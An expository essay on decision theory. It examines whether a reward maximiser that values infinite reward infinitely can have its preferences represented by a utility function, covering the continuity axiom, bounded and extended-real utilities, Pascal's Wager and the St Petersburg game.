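# Infinite reward and the coherent representation of a reward maximiser's preferences

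## Rewards, lotteries and what it means to represent a preference

A reward maximiser is an agent that picks whichever option it expects to bring the most reward, a number it collects as it acts. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, usually describes such an agent with a utility function, which assigns real numbers to possible outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the highest expected number. This works well for modest finite rewards but causes problems when an option might yield infinite reward. Infinity is not a real number, and an agent that wants as much reward as possible seems bound to prefer even a tiny chance of infinite reward to any finite amount for certain. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, report that some decision theorists rule out infinite values entirely, while others accept them and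 look for mathematics that can handle them.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a complete result of the agent's choice. For an agent that acts many times, an outcome is the whole history of what it observed, did and received. A lottery (philosophers also write "prospect") is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. A certain outcome also counts as a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1. Mixing lotteries $A$ and $B$ produces another lottery, $pA + (1-p)B$, which gives the agent $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

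A preference is a comparison between two lotteries. Representing an agent's preferences means giving each lottery a number so that the better-liked lottery always gets the higher number. If only the order matters, such numbers exist for any ranking of finitely many options that has no gaps or cycles, and any other numbers in the same order work equally well.

Numbers that record only order are no use for averaging, though. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two even-odds gambles, one between prizes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the top prize from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble has the higher average. Numbers used to calculate an expected value must therefore represent the distances between prizes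 as well as their order.

Lotteries supply that information. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they find the gamble exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so we can assign 0 to Amsterdam, 3/4 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. Multiplying by four and adding one gives 1, 4 and 5, which would do just as well. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the person's preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps.

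### Reward and utility

A reward is a number built into the agent's task. Whoever sets up a chess-playing program might pay it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The return of a history is its total reward,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

where $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the rewards in order and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum, and with a smaller $\gamma$ later rewards count for less.

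Utility is only a description of an agent's preferences, which an observer infers from those preferences, as in the holiday example. The agent never receives it. The essay *Utility versus Reward function* makes a similar distinction. A reward function assigns numbers to histories of actions and observations, and the agent collects those numbers, whereas a utility function assigns numbers to ways the world might be, which the agent can only make more or less probable. The two are often interchangeable. If an agent knows that it will act a fixed number of times, then for every reward function there is a utility function that produces the same behaviour when maximised, and vice versa.

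With no fixed end, the match between utility and reward is only partial. Take a utility function that gives 1 if the agent presses the left button forever and 0 if it ever presses the right one. The essay's method for turning utility into reward uses the agent's expected utility under some reference policy. If that policy eventually presses the right button, the expected utility is zero at every point, so every reward is zero too, and a reward maximiser has no reason to keep pressing left.

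*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) derives rewards from utility more directly. It starts from preferences over lotteries on histories. Given a utility function for these preferences, it defines the reward for each step as the change in utility that the step makes, so the rewards add up to the utility of the history. But each reward may depend on everything that came before. Making rewards depend only on the latest step requires an extra axiom about how delay affects preferences.

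*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, which is harmless in its setting because it derives the rewards from preferences. With infinite reward it is safer to distinguish the two, because a task can give an infinite reward to an agent whose preferences assign that reward a finite utility.

The question matters for reward maximisers in particular because of the reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientists Rich Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical signal the agent receives. If this is right, even a goal that puts one thing infinitely above another must be expressible as reward.

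### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account of when an agent's preferences fit a utility function. It rests on four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate mainly with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It may like an apple and a banana equally, but it cannot have no view about them.
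2. Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate prefers apples to chocolate.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate", however the coin is weighted, so long as heads is possible.
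4. Continuity (the Archimedean axiom): if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. If an apple is best and chocolate worst, some coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

All four axioms have critics. Completeness holds almost automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, since the agent has to choose something. It seems much more doubtful if a preference is a judgement about what is better, which is how most philosophers understand it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual defence of transitivity is that cyclical preferences expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.

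The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer \$2,400 for certain to a draw from 100 tickets in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 pay \$2,500 and 66 pay \$2,400. If those 66 tickets are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the draw with the \$2,500 prizes, although the change affects both options equally.

One objection to continuity is that many people feel no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for \$10. The encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a \$10 bill. This is fair as a description of how people behave, but it does not show that an agent with stricter priorities would be making a mistake.

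The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $o_i$. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: any other function that does the job has the form $au + b$, with $a$ positive. Nothing in this requires the agent to calculate anything, or even to have heard of utility.

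The proof extends the holiday example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. For every outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability $q$ at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a $q$ chance of the best and a $1-q$ chance of the worst. This $q$ is the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's rank. The resulting lottery yields only the best or worst outcome, and its chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. Without continuity, such a $q$ may not exist.

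### Three outcomes: Z, F and I

Three outcomes are enough to pose the problem: a history $Z$ with no reward, a history $F$ with one unit of reward, and a history $I$ with infinite reward. Any reward maximiser prefers $I$ to $F$ and $F$ to $Z$. This fixes the order of the outcomes but not how strongly the maximiser prefers one to another.

An agent could assign utilities of 0 to $Z$, 1 to $F$ and 1,000 to $I$. It would be indifferent between $F$ for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $I$ with $Z$ otherwise, and would choose $F$ over a one-in-a-million chance of $I$. This agent satisfies all four axioms, and it does not treat $I$ as infinitely good, whatever the reward counter reads.

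The problem case is an agent for which $I$ is an infinite outcome, meaning one that the agent prefers, at any positive real probability, to every finite reward. For this agent

$$pI + (1-p)Z \succ F \quad \text{for every } p > 0,$$

where $\succ$ stands for "is better than", and the same holds with a billion units of reward in place of $F$. Decision theorists call such preferences non-Archimedean. They are what one would expect from an agent that maximises expected reward and takes the word "infinite" at face value, since a millionth of an infinite amount is still infinite. They also violate continuity, as Shakerinava and colleagues show for the mirror image, an outcome that is infinitely bad.

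### Three ways for infinity to enter

$I$ is a single outcome that is infinitely good, and the reason it is infinitely good doesn't affect the example. The classic case is Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs the finite sacrifices of a religious life. It is difficult to find a value for $I$ that works properly in expected-value calculations. The agent faces only three outcomes, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies directly, and the axiom that fails is continuity.

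Infinity can also come from an endless stream of finite rewards, such as one unit at every step forever. No single reward is remarkable, but the plain sum grows without limit. A stream of two units per step has the same infinite total, and yet it is better at every step. So the agent needs a way to rank histories whose totals tie at infinity, and a value for "infinite reward" does not provide one. (Discounting avoids the tie if the rewards themselves stay within fixed limits: at $\gamma = 0.9$ the two streams are worth 10 and 20.)

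A lottery can have an infinite expected payoff even if every possible payoff is finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one unit to the expected reward, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what the game is worth to an agent that values each extra unit equally. The first $n$ tosses are worth $n$ units, so the whole game is worth more than any finite reward. But the game is certain to pay a finite amount, so anything better than every finite reward, such as $I$, is better than the game. The game therefore ranks above every finite reward and below $I$, and no single outcome could be exactly as good as the game.

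A remedy for one of these puzzles need not help with the others, although people often treat them as a single puzzle about "infinite utility". A number system with infinite values may give $I$ a sensible utility, but Russell and Isaacs argue that it cannot do this for the St Petersburg game, because any proposed value is too low or too high. The puzzles also differ in whether the theorem covers them. The version that Bowling and colleagues use covers finite histories and lotteries with finitely many possible results, so it excludes the endless stream and the St Petersburg game.

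### Two meanings of "coherent"

The word "coherent" has two uses in this literature. In one, an agent is coherent if some utility function represents its preferences, so that it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. In the other, an agent is coherent if it never pursues a dominated strategy. EJT's *There are no coherence theorems* defines a dominated strategy as one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none.

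Coherence arguments connect the two meanings. Their premise is that an agent with no representing utility function will sooner or later choose dominated strategies, and they conclude that a sufficiently capable or rational agent must have one. EJT objects that no theorem establishes the premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which writers often cite for it, links a set of axioms to a kind of numerical description. It contains nothing about strategies, trades or losses, so it bears only on the first meaning.

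An agent can satisfy one of the two meanings without the other. EJT argues that an agent with incomplete preferences, which no single utility function can represent, can still avoid dominated strategies by refusing to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Conversely, Russell and Isaacs describe a buyer who maximises expected money in every gamble with finitely many results, as the theorem describes. Once she owns a St Petersburg ticket, her preferences lead her to pay \$50 for a trip to swap it for another, and then come home with the original one.

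## Why ordinary real-number utilities cannot make one outcome infinitely better

Suppose $I$ is an infinite outcome for an agent, so the agent prefers any chance of $I$, however small, to one sure unit of reward. Suppose also that a real-valued utility function $u$ represents its preferences. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so we can set $u(Z)=0$ and $u(F)=1$. The agent prefers $I$ to $F$, so $u(I)$ is some real number $M$ greater than 1.

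Now offer the agent a lottery that yields $I$ with probability $1/(2M)$ and $Z$ otherwise. The expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{2M}\cdot M + \left(1-\frac{1}{2M}\right)\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{2},$$

which is less than the 1 that $F$ is worth. An agent that maximised this function would therefore choose $F$. But our agent prefers the lottery, because $1/(2M)$ is a positive probability, so the function does not represent its preferences after all. Raising $M$ only moves the problem: if $M$ is a trillion, the function goes wrong at a 1 in two trillion chance of $I$.

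Fixing the top of the scale instead doesn't help. Let $u(I)=1$ and $u(Z)=0$. A lottery that gives $I$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise is then worth $p$, and $F$ must be worth less than $p$ for every positive $p$. The only real number that is at least 0 and smaller than every positive number is 0. So $F$ gets the same utility as $Z$, although the agent prefers $F$. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, quotes the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel making this point about Pascal's Wager. On a scale that stops at salvation, all worldly goods would measure 0, and someone who prefers some of them to others would appear indifferent among them.

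### The axiom that fails

Continuity requires some mixture of $I$ and $Z$ to be exactly as good as $F$, but for this agent no mixture is. With no chance of $I$, the mixture is just $Z$, which is worse than $F$, and with any chance of $I$, it is better than $F$. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a dial that controls the probability of winning a prize. If the prize is ordinary, turning the dial down makes the gamble steadily less attractive, until at some setting it is exactly as good as \$1 for certain. If the prize is salvation and its value is infinite, the gamble is better than the dollar at every setting above 0 and worse at 0.

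Real-valued expected utility leaves no room for such a jump. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, give the short proof. If three outcomes have utilities $r' > r > r''$, then the middle one equals a mixture of the other two in which the best has probability

$$p = \frac{r-r''}{r'-r''}.$$

Utilities of 10, 7 and 2, for example, give $p = 5/8$. For $I$, $F$ and $Z$ the formula gives $p = 1/M$, which is above zero for any $M$. Any agent that maximises the expected value of a real-valued function therefore satisfies continuity, even if continuity is not assumed as an axiom.

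An agent can violate continuity and still satisfy the other three axioms. One example is an agent that ranks lotteries over $Z$, $F$ and $I$ by their chance of $I$, and uses the chance of $F$ only to break ties. It can compare any two lotteries, and its ranking has no cycles. It also satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shrinks any difference between their chances of $I$ or $F$ but doesn't reverse or eliminate it, and equal chances stay equal.

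Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey built classical versions of expected utility theory that derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Hájek and Jackson point out that these versions also rule out infinite utilities, because each includes a form of continuity.

The proof relies only on the agent's preferences about $I$, not on the reward in $I$ being infinite. Bartha likewise defines infinite value purely by preferences between gambles. An agent whose reward counter stops at 100 could have the same preferences about reaching 100, and real-valued utilities could not represent them either.

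### What real numbers can do

The simplest attempt gives $x$ units of finite reward a utility of $x$, and gives $I$ some enormous utility $M$. This does not even put $I$ on top, because a finite reward of $M+1$ beats it. To rank $I$ above every finite reward, the utilities of finite rewards need a ceiling. One function that provides it is

$$u(x)=\frac{x}{1+x}, \qquad u(I)=1.$$

One unit of reward has a utility of 0.5, nine units have a utility of 0.9 and 99 units have a utility of 0.99. More reward is always better, no finite amount reaches a utility of 1, and infinite reward is better than any finite amount. Since the agent maximises expected real-valued utility, it satisfies all four axioms.

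But this agent does not care about infinite reward as our original agent does. Offered one unit for certain or a 40% chance of infinite reward and otherwise nothing, it takes the unit, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Offered 99 units for certain or a 98% chance of infinite reward, it takes the 99 units. The squashing that keeps the utilities of finite rewards below $I$ also brings those of large rewards close to $I$, so the agent considers infinite reward only slightly better than 99 units.

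We can relieve the crowding by raising $u(I)$ to 1,000 and leaving the finite utilities alone. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $I$ is then worth 1, which is more than any finite reward. Smaller chances are still worse than some finite reward. For example, a one-in-two-thousand chance is worth 0.5, so two units for certain are better. Raising $u(I)$ further lowers the threshold to one in a million or one in a billion, but no real value of $u(I)$ removes it.

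| Utilities | Is $I$ better than every finite reward? | Which chances of $I$ beat every finite reward? | Neutral to risk in finite reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u(x)=x$, $u(I)=1{,}000$ | No | None | Yes |
| $u(x)=x/(1+x)$, $u(I)=1$ | Yes | Only certainty | No |
| $u(x)=x/(1+x)$, $u(I)=1{,}000$ | Yes | One in a thousand or better | No |

So real numbers can represent a preference for infinite reward, or for any chance of it above some fixed minimum, over every finite reward. But they cannot represent a preference for every chance of infinite reward, however small, over every finite reward.

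In practice, a large finite utility may be enough. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them assigns to God's existence. A large enough finite utility for salvation would make the argument work at that probability and at every higher one, without violating continuity. The same is true for a reward maximiser that will only ever face a finite list of lotteries, each with finitely many possible results. If finite rewards keep their face value, and $I$ has a finite utility $M$ larger than the biggest difference in expected finite reward on the list divided by the smallest non-zero difference in the chance of $I$, the agent will make the same choices as one that values $I$ infinitely. No finite record of such choices could therefore prove that an agent values something infinitely rather than enormously.

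### The price of a ceiling

The squashed function also changes how the agent treats ordinary rewards. A sure 1.5 units has utility $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. An even chance of 0 or 3 units has the same expected reward, but its expected utility is only $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$, the same as a sure 0.6 units. The agent would give up more than half of its expected reward to avoid the gamble, so it no longer maximises expected reward even when infinite reward is not on offer.

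A gentler function makes this distortion less noticeable. With $u(x)=Kx/(K+x)$ and $K$ equal to a million, the agent is almost neutral to risk over a few units, and the distortion shows up only at rewards that are not small compared with a million. But no bounded function removes it altogether, because a utility that rises by the same amount with every unit of reward eventually exceeds any bound. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that bounding utility makes us change our values even in finite cases, although he mainly has in mind bounds used to handle lotteries with infinitely many possible payoffs. For example, we could no longer hold that creating an additional happy life is equally good however many others there are.

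Chen and Rubio test the limits of real-number utilities with an agent they call Theresa, who is choosing between two gods that each offer their followers an infinitely good afterlife. She is 60% confident in Odin and 40% confident in Ra, so she sides with Odin, and no amount of money from the Cult of Ra would change her mind. If salvation had a finite utility $n$, siding with Odin would be worth only $0.2n$ more than siding with Ra. If she valued every dollar equally, a large enough bribe would outweigh that difference.

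One could reply that extra dollars matter less and less to Theresa, so that all the money in the world is worth less than $0.2n$. Chen and Rubio respond by shrinking the gap in her confidence to $1/n$. If she still refuses every bribe, all the money in the world must be worth less than one unit of utility to her, and even less if she refuses at a smaller gap. They find this psychology at least as implausible as one in which every dollar counts equally. That seems right if Theresa would refuse at every gap, however small, but someone who doubts that anybody is like her has little reason to be persuaded.

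### Does rationality require continuity?

If rationality requires continuity, then real-valued utility leaves out nothing important, and agents like Theresa are making a mistake. The usual evidence is that people accept small risks of death for small gains, as with the \$10 bill in the street. As the economists Chanel and Chichilnisky describe it, expected utility theory values a life by the low probability of death that someone would accept in return for extra payment. Suppose a person is only just willing to take a one-in-a-million risk of death for \$10, and each dollar matters equally to them. Then staying alive is worth a finite amount to them, about \$10 million. On this view, people who call something infinitely valuable are exaggerating, because their choices imply a finite value.

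The jump at zero is also odd. If $I$ is infinitely good, the difference between no chance of $I$ and a one-in-a-trillion chance matters more than any finite reward, but an agent that has to estimate its probabilities will often be unable to tell the two apart.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant that accepting tiny everyday risks may be reasonable. But defenders of continuity would need to show that refusing them is unreasonable, and that doesn't follow.

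Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take more seriously an objection about repeated refusals. Someone who turns down a dollar a million times, each time to avoid a one in $10^{1000}$ risk, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in $10^{994}$. They answer that a single decision can be reasonable even if the corresponding policy is not. An agent that puts one thing infinitely above another can answer more simply that a million dollars doesn't compensate for the total risk either, so its policy agrees with its single decisions. We may find that policy absurd, but this is a disagreement with the agent's values and doesn't show that the agent is inconsistent.

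The philosopher Larry Temkin considered a series of yearly incomes that begins above \$1 million and falls a dollar at a time to zero. Continuity looks undeniable for neighbouring incomes, since a good enough chance of gaining a dollar surely makes up for a risk of losing one. Temkin argued that this mild assumption implies continuity for the whole series. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that his proof was circular because it assumed real-valued expected utility, but they supply a better proof.

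Their proof is easiest to follow with five outcomes, $a$ to $e$, ordered from best to worst. By continuity for neighbours, $b$ is as good as some mixture of $a$ and $c$, $c$ is as good as some mixture of $b$ and $d$, and $d$ is as good as some mixture of $c$ and $e$. Replacing $c$ in the mixture for $b$ with its equivalent, and then $d$ with its equivalent, gives a compound lottery that is exactly as good as $b$ and carries some risk of $e$. If each mixture gives a 9/10 chance of the better outcome, that risk is 1 in 1,000. For the full series of incomes, it follows that some risk of destitution is worth taking for a lottery whose best prize is one extra dollar. Beyond continuity for neighbours, the proof assumes only that indifference is transitive and that swapping a prize for an equally good one leaves a lottery's value unchanged.

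This argument has little force against infinite reward, because it needs a finite series of small steps from one end to the other. Adding one unit at a time to $F$ produces ever larger finite rewards but never reaches $I$. Any finite series from $F$ to $I$ must contain an infinite step, and continuity fails there. The argument is a stronger objection to the view that poverty is infinitely worse than wealth. Even there, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt the starting assumption. Somewhere in the series a satisfactory income becomes an unsatisfactory one, and a person might reasonably refuse to risk crossing that line for a dollar. We fail to notice this exception because the line is vague, much as we fail to notice which grain we must remove before a heap of sand stops being a heap.

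Critics of continuity add that some things seem to be worth infinitely more than others. Ord reaches this view by assigning infinite numbers to the expected values of gambles. On his account, any ordinary chance of an eternity in heaven is worth infinitely more than playing the St Petersburg game. He considers it reasonable either to give up continuity or to restate it so that the balancing probability can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Chen and Rubio argue that Theresa's outlook is possible and that a decision theory should be able to model her deliberations. If they are right, continuity distinguishes one kind of preference from another but is not a requirement on every agent.

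The essay *VNM expected utility theory* also treats continuity as the biggest weakness of the standard theory when taken as a guide to how agents should choose. In its harshest reading, the axiom forbids you to prefer green socks to red ones unless you would sacrifice some small chance of whatever you care about most in order to get the green pair. That is a surprisingly strong demand to place on a taste in socks. (Arguments from sure losses are weaker here too: *Money-Pump Arguments* presents compelling money pumps in support of the other three axioms, but not for continuity.)

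### McClennen's objection

Even if an agent may reject continuity, it is not obvious that it can still calculate expected utilities. The philosopher Edward McClennen raised this difficulty against Pascal's Wager in 1994. Pascal multiplies an infinite utility by the probability that God exists, gets an infinite result, and concludes that we should wager for God because we should maximise expected utility. But the standard justification for maximising expected utility is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which assumes continuity, and an infinite utility violates that assumption.

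Bartha explains that the loss matters because rational agents try to satisfy their preferences as well as possible, and the theorem guarantees that they do so by maximising expected utility. Without that guarantee, a gamble might be better or worse for the agent than its expected utility indicates. A reward maximiser likewise cannot defend a gamble on $I$ merely by pointing out that a millionth of an infinite amount is still infinite. It first needs a reason to think that such products reflect its preferences.

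Bartha responds by reversing the order of the argument. Calling salvation infinitely valuable already means that any chance of it beats any worldly prize, so the preference for the gamble is the starting point and a calculation can't justify it. We then need a kind of utility that represents such preferences, and a theorem showing that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists several candidates, including lists of numbers, number systems with infinite members, and Bartha's ratios of utilities.

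Melvin Hausner published a theorem of this kind in 1954 that uses lists of numbers. Another, in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009), stays especially close to the original. It keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, but requires continuity only among lotteries over finitely valuable outcomes. It also adds an axiom that any positive chance of an infinitely valuable outcome is preferred to everything below it. Herzberg notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that such utilities were possible.

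Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, replies to McClennen with a theorem that allows infinite utilities. The theorem keeps a weakened form of continuity, in which the balancing probabilities may be infinitesimal. Chen and Rubio prove a similar result with a different number system. This approach requires the agent to have preferences about lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities, which is a demanding assumption because the agent may never face such a lottery. Herzberg's 2009 theorem avoids this requirement because it uses only ordinary probabilities.

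These results answer McClennen's complaint that nothing supports the rule once continuity is dropped, but they do not justify the original calculation. That calculation treats half of infinity as infinity, whereas in all these theorems a half chance of $I$ is worth less than $I$ for certain.

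## Adding infinity to the real numbers

If every real number is too small to be the utility of $I$, an obvious remedy is to add a large enough number. The extended real numbers are the real numbers together with two new elements, $\infty$ and $-\infty$. Every real number is less than $\infty$ and greater than $-\infty$. A reward maximiser can then value $x$ units of finite reward at $x$ and infinite reward at $\infty$.

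### Arithmetic with infinity

To calculate expected utilities we need rules for adding and multiplying the new elements. Bartha gives the standard ones. For every real number $x$,

$$x+\infty=\infty, \qquad x\cdot\infty=\infty \ \text{ if } x>0, \qquad 0\cdot\infty=0.$$

Infinity plus infinity is infinity, and the rules for $-\infty$ mirror those for $\infty$. By convention, $0\cdot\infty$ is 0, which is sensible because a lottery with no chance of $I$ should be worth only what its other prizes are worth.

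The expression $\infty-\infty$ is undefined, and setting it equal to a real number $c$ would lead to a contradiction. Since $1+\infty=\infty$, the sum $1+\infty-\infty$ equals $\infty-\infty$, which is $c$. But if we do the subtraction first, the same sum equals $1+c$, and no real number satisfies $c=1+c$.

Under these rules, a lottery that gives $I$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise is worth $p\cdot\infty+(1-p)\cdot 0=\infty$ for every positive $p$. Any chance of infinite reward therefore beats every finite reward, while the agent remains neutral to risk among finite rewards. No real-valued utility function could achieve this. Unfortunately, the lottery is worth $\infty$ whether $p$ is 0.99 or one in a trillion. This is because adding a finite number to infinity, or multiplying infinity by a positive finite number, leaves it unchanged, a property Chen and Rubio call absorption.

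### Which axioms fail

Bartha shows that infinite utilities conflict with three of the standard axioms. One is the better-prizes condition, his version of independence, which requires that replacing a prize in a lottery with a better one improves the lottery. An even chance of $I$ or $Z$ is worth $\tfrac12\cdot\infty+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\infty$, and replacing $Z$ with $F$ gives a lottery worth $\tfrac12\cdot\infty+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\infty$. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, even though it prefers $F$ to $Z$.

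The better-chances condition requires the agent to prefer a higher chance of the better of two prizes. A 90% chance of $I$, with $F$ otherwise, is worth $0.9\cdot\infty+0.1\cdot 1=\infty$. A 10% chance is worth $0.1\cdot\infty+0.9\cdot 1=\infty$, so the agent is indifferent between the two gambles.

Continuity fails as well, because a mixture of $I$ and $Z$ is worth either 0 or $\infty$, and never exactly 1.

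The failure of continuity is harmless here, since we set out to represent an agent that violates it, but the other two failures are a problem. An agent can put $I$ infinitely far above $F$ and still prefer a 90% chance of $I$ to a 10% chance, as we saw with the agent that ranks lotteries by their chance of $I$ and uses the chance of $F$ to break ties. Extended-real utilities misdescribe that agent and are correct only for a much stranger one, which is indifferent among all lotteries that offer any chance of $I$.

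### Six coin flips

Chen and Rubio illustrate the problem with six gambles on a coin toss. All six offer infinite utility on heads. On tails, three offer a finite amount of utility and the other three an infinite loss.

| Gamble | Chance of heads | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | 50% | $\infty$ | 0 | $\infty$ |
| $G_2$ | 50% | $\infty$ | 10,000 | $\infty$ |
| $G_3$ | 50% | $\infty$ | −10,000 | $\infty$ |
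| $G_4$ | 50% | $\infty$ | $-\infty$ | Undefined |
| $G_5$ | 90% | $\infty$ | $-\infty$ | Undefined |
| $G_6$ | 10% | $\infty$ | $-\infty$ | Undefined |

$G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ give the same reward on heads, but on tails $G_2$ gives 10,000 units more than $G_1$, which gives 10,000 more than $G_3$. By dominance, $G_2$ is better than $G_1$, and $G_1$ is better than $G_3$, yet all three have the same expected utility. $G_5$ is clearly better than $G_4$, and $G_4$ is better than $G_6$, but their expected utilities are undefined because each has the form $\infty-\infty$.

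One might suspect that the symbol $\infty$ is just too vague, and that mathematicians have more exact infinities to offer. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets has two kinds, and Chen and Rubio reject both. Cardinal numbers, which measure the size of sets, have the absorption property too: half of $\aleph_0$, the number of whole numbers, is still $\aleph_0$, and adding 5,000 makes no difference. Ordinal numbers, which measure position in a sequence, don't absorb in the same way, but the result of adding them depends on their order. If $\omega$ is the first infinite ordinal, $1+\omega$ equals $\omega$ while $\omega+1$ is larger. The value of a lottery would then depend on the order in which we listed its prizes. (Chen and Rubio's own choice is the surreal numbers, which give each of the six gambles a different value.)

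Another response is to stop calculating expected values. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one option has a 45% chance of $\infty$, a 45% chance of $-\infty$ and a 10% chance of 10 units, and a second is the same except that it gives 11 units instead of 10. Neither has a defined expected value, so a rule based on expected value permits either choice, but the second option stochastically dominates the first. More generally, if two options have the same chances of infinite gain and of infinite loss, the agent can ignore the infinite outcomes and compare the rest.

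Stochastic dominance also ranks the coin flips as Chen and Rubio do, but it leaves many other pairs unranked. For example, it can't rank a 50% chance of $I$ (otherwise nothing) against a 40% chance of $I$ (otherwise 10 units). The 50% lottery is more likely to yield infinite reward, but the 40% lottery is more likely to yield at least 10 units. An agent that values $I$ infinitely prefers the 50% lottery, and we still need a way to represent that preference.

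Extended-real values also give the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite average payoff but only finite outcomes, the same value as getting the infinite outcome $I$ for certain. Ord observes that the standard approach treats all probability distributions with a positive infinite mean as equivalent.

### Pascal's Wager and the coin toss

The tie among chances of $I$ is best known as an objection to Pascal's Wager. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs the Wager from three premises. These are that rationality requires you to give God's existence some positive probability $q$, that it requires you to maximise expected utility, and that the utilities are as follows, where $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are finite.

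| | God exists (probability $q$) | God does not exist (probability $1-q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | $\infty$ | $f_1$ |
| Wager against God | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |

"Wagering for God" means taking up a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. Its expected utility is $q\cdot\infty+(1-q)f_1=\infty$, while that of wagering against God is $qf_2+(1-q)f_3$, which is finite. So it seems that you must wager for God, whatever the value of $q$. The extended reals also fit Pascal's statement that adding one to infinity adds nothing.

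Most critics have attacked the premises. Hájek, developing points by Richard Jeffrey and the philosopher Antony Duff, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true. Suppose you toss a fair coin, and wager for God on heads and against God on tails. The expected utility of this plan is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\infty+\tfrac12\,[\,qf_2+(1-q)f_3\,]=\infty,$$

exactly the same as for wagering outright. Decision theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. You could equally well wager for God only if a die lands on six, or, in an example from Hájek and Jackson, only if your ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. Each plan has infinite expected utility, and the instruction to maximise expected utility gives no reason to prefer one to another.

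The problem arises even without a randomising device. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes for a beer might still wager for God one day, and so might someone who worships the devil to avoid doing so. If you give that possibility any positive probability, the beer and the devil worship also have infinite expected utility. Hájek concludes that all of a rational agent's actions tie for the highest expected utility. He treats this as a reductio, arguing that practical reasoning is obviously not useless, so we must give up either decision theory or this way of using infinite utilities in it.

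### Regularity

According to a principle called regularity, a rational agent must give such possibilities a positive probability, because only contradictions get probability 0 and only logical truths get probability 1. One argument for regularity is that an agent who gives probability 0 to something possible is being dogmatic, since no later evidence could change its mind. Another, due to the philosopher Abner Shimony, is that an agent who gives probability 0 to a possible event will regard as fair a bet on which it loses money if the event occurs and gains nothing otherwise.

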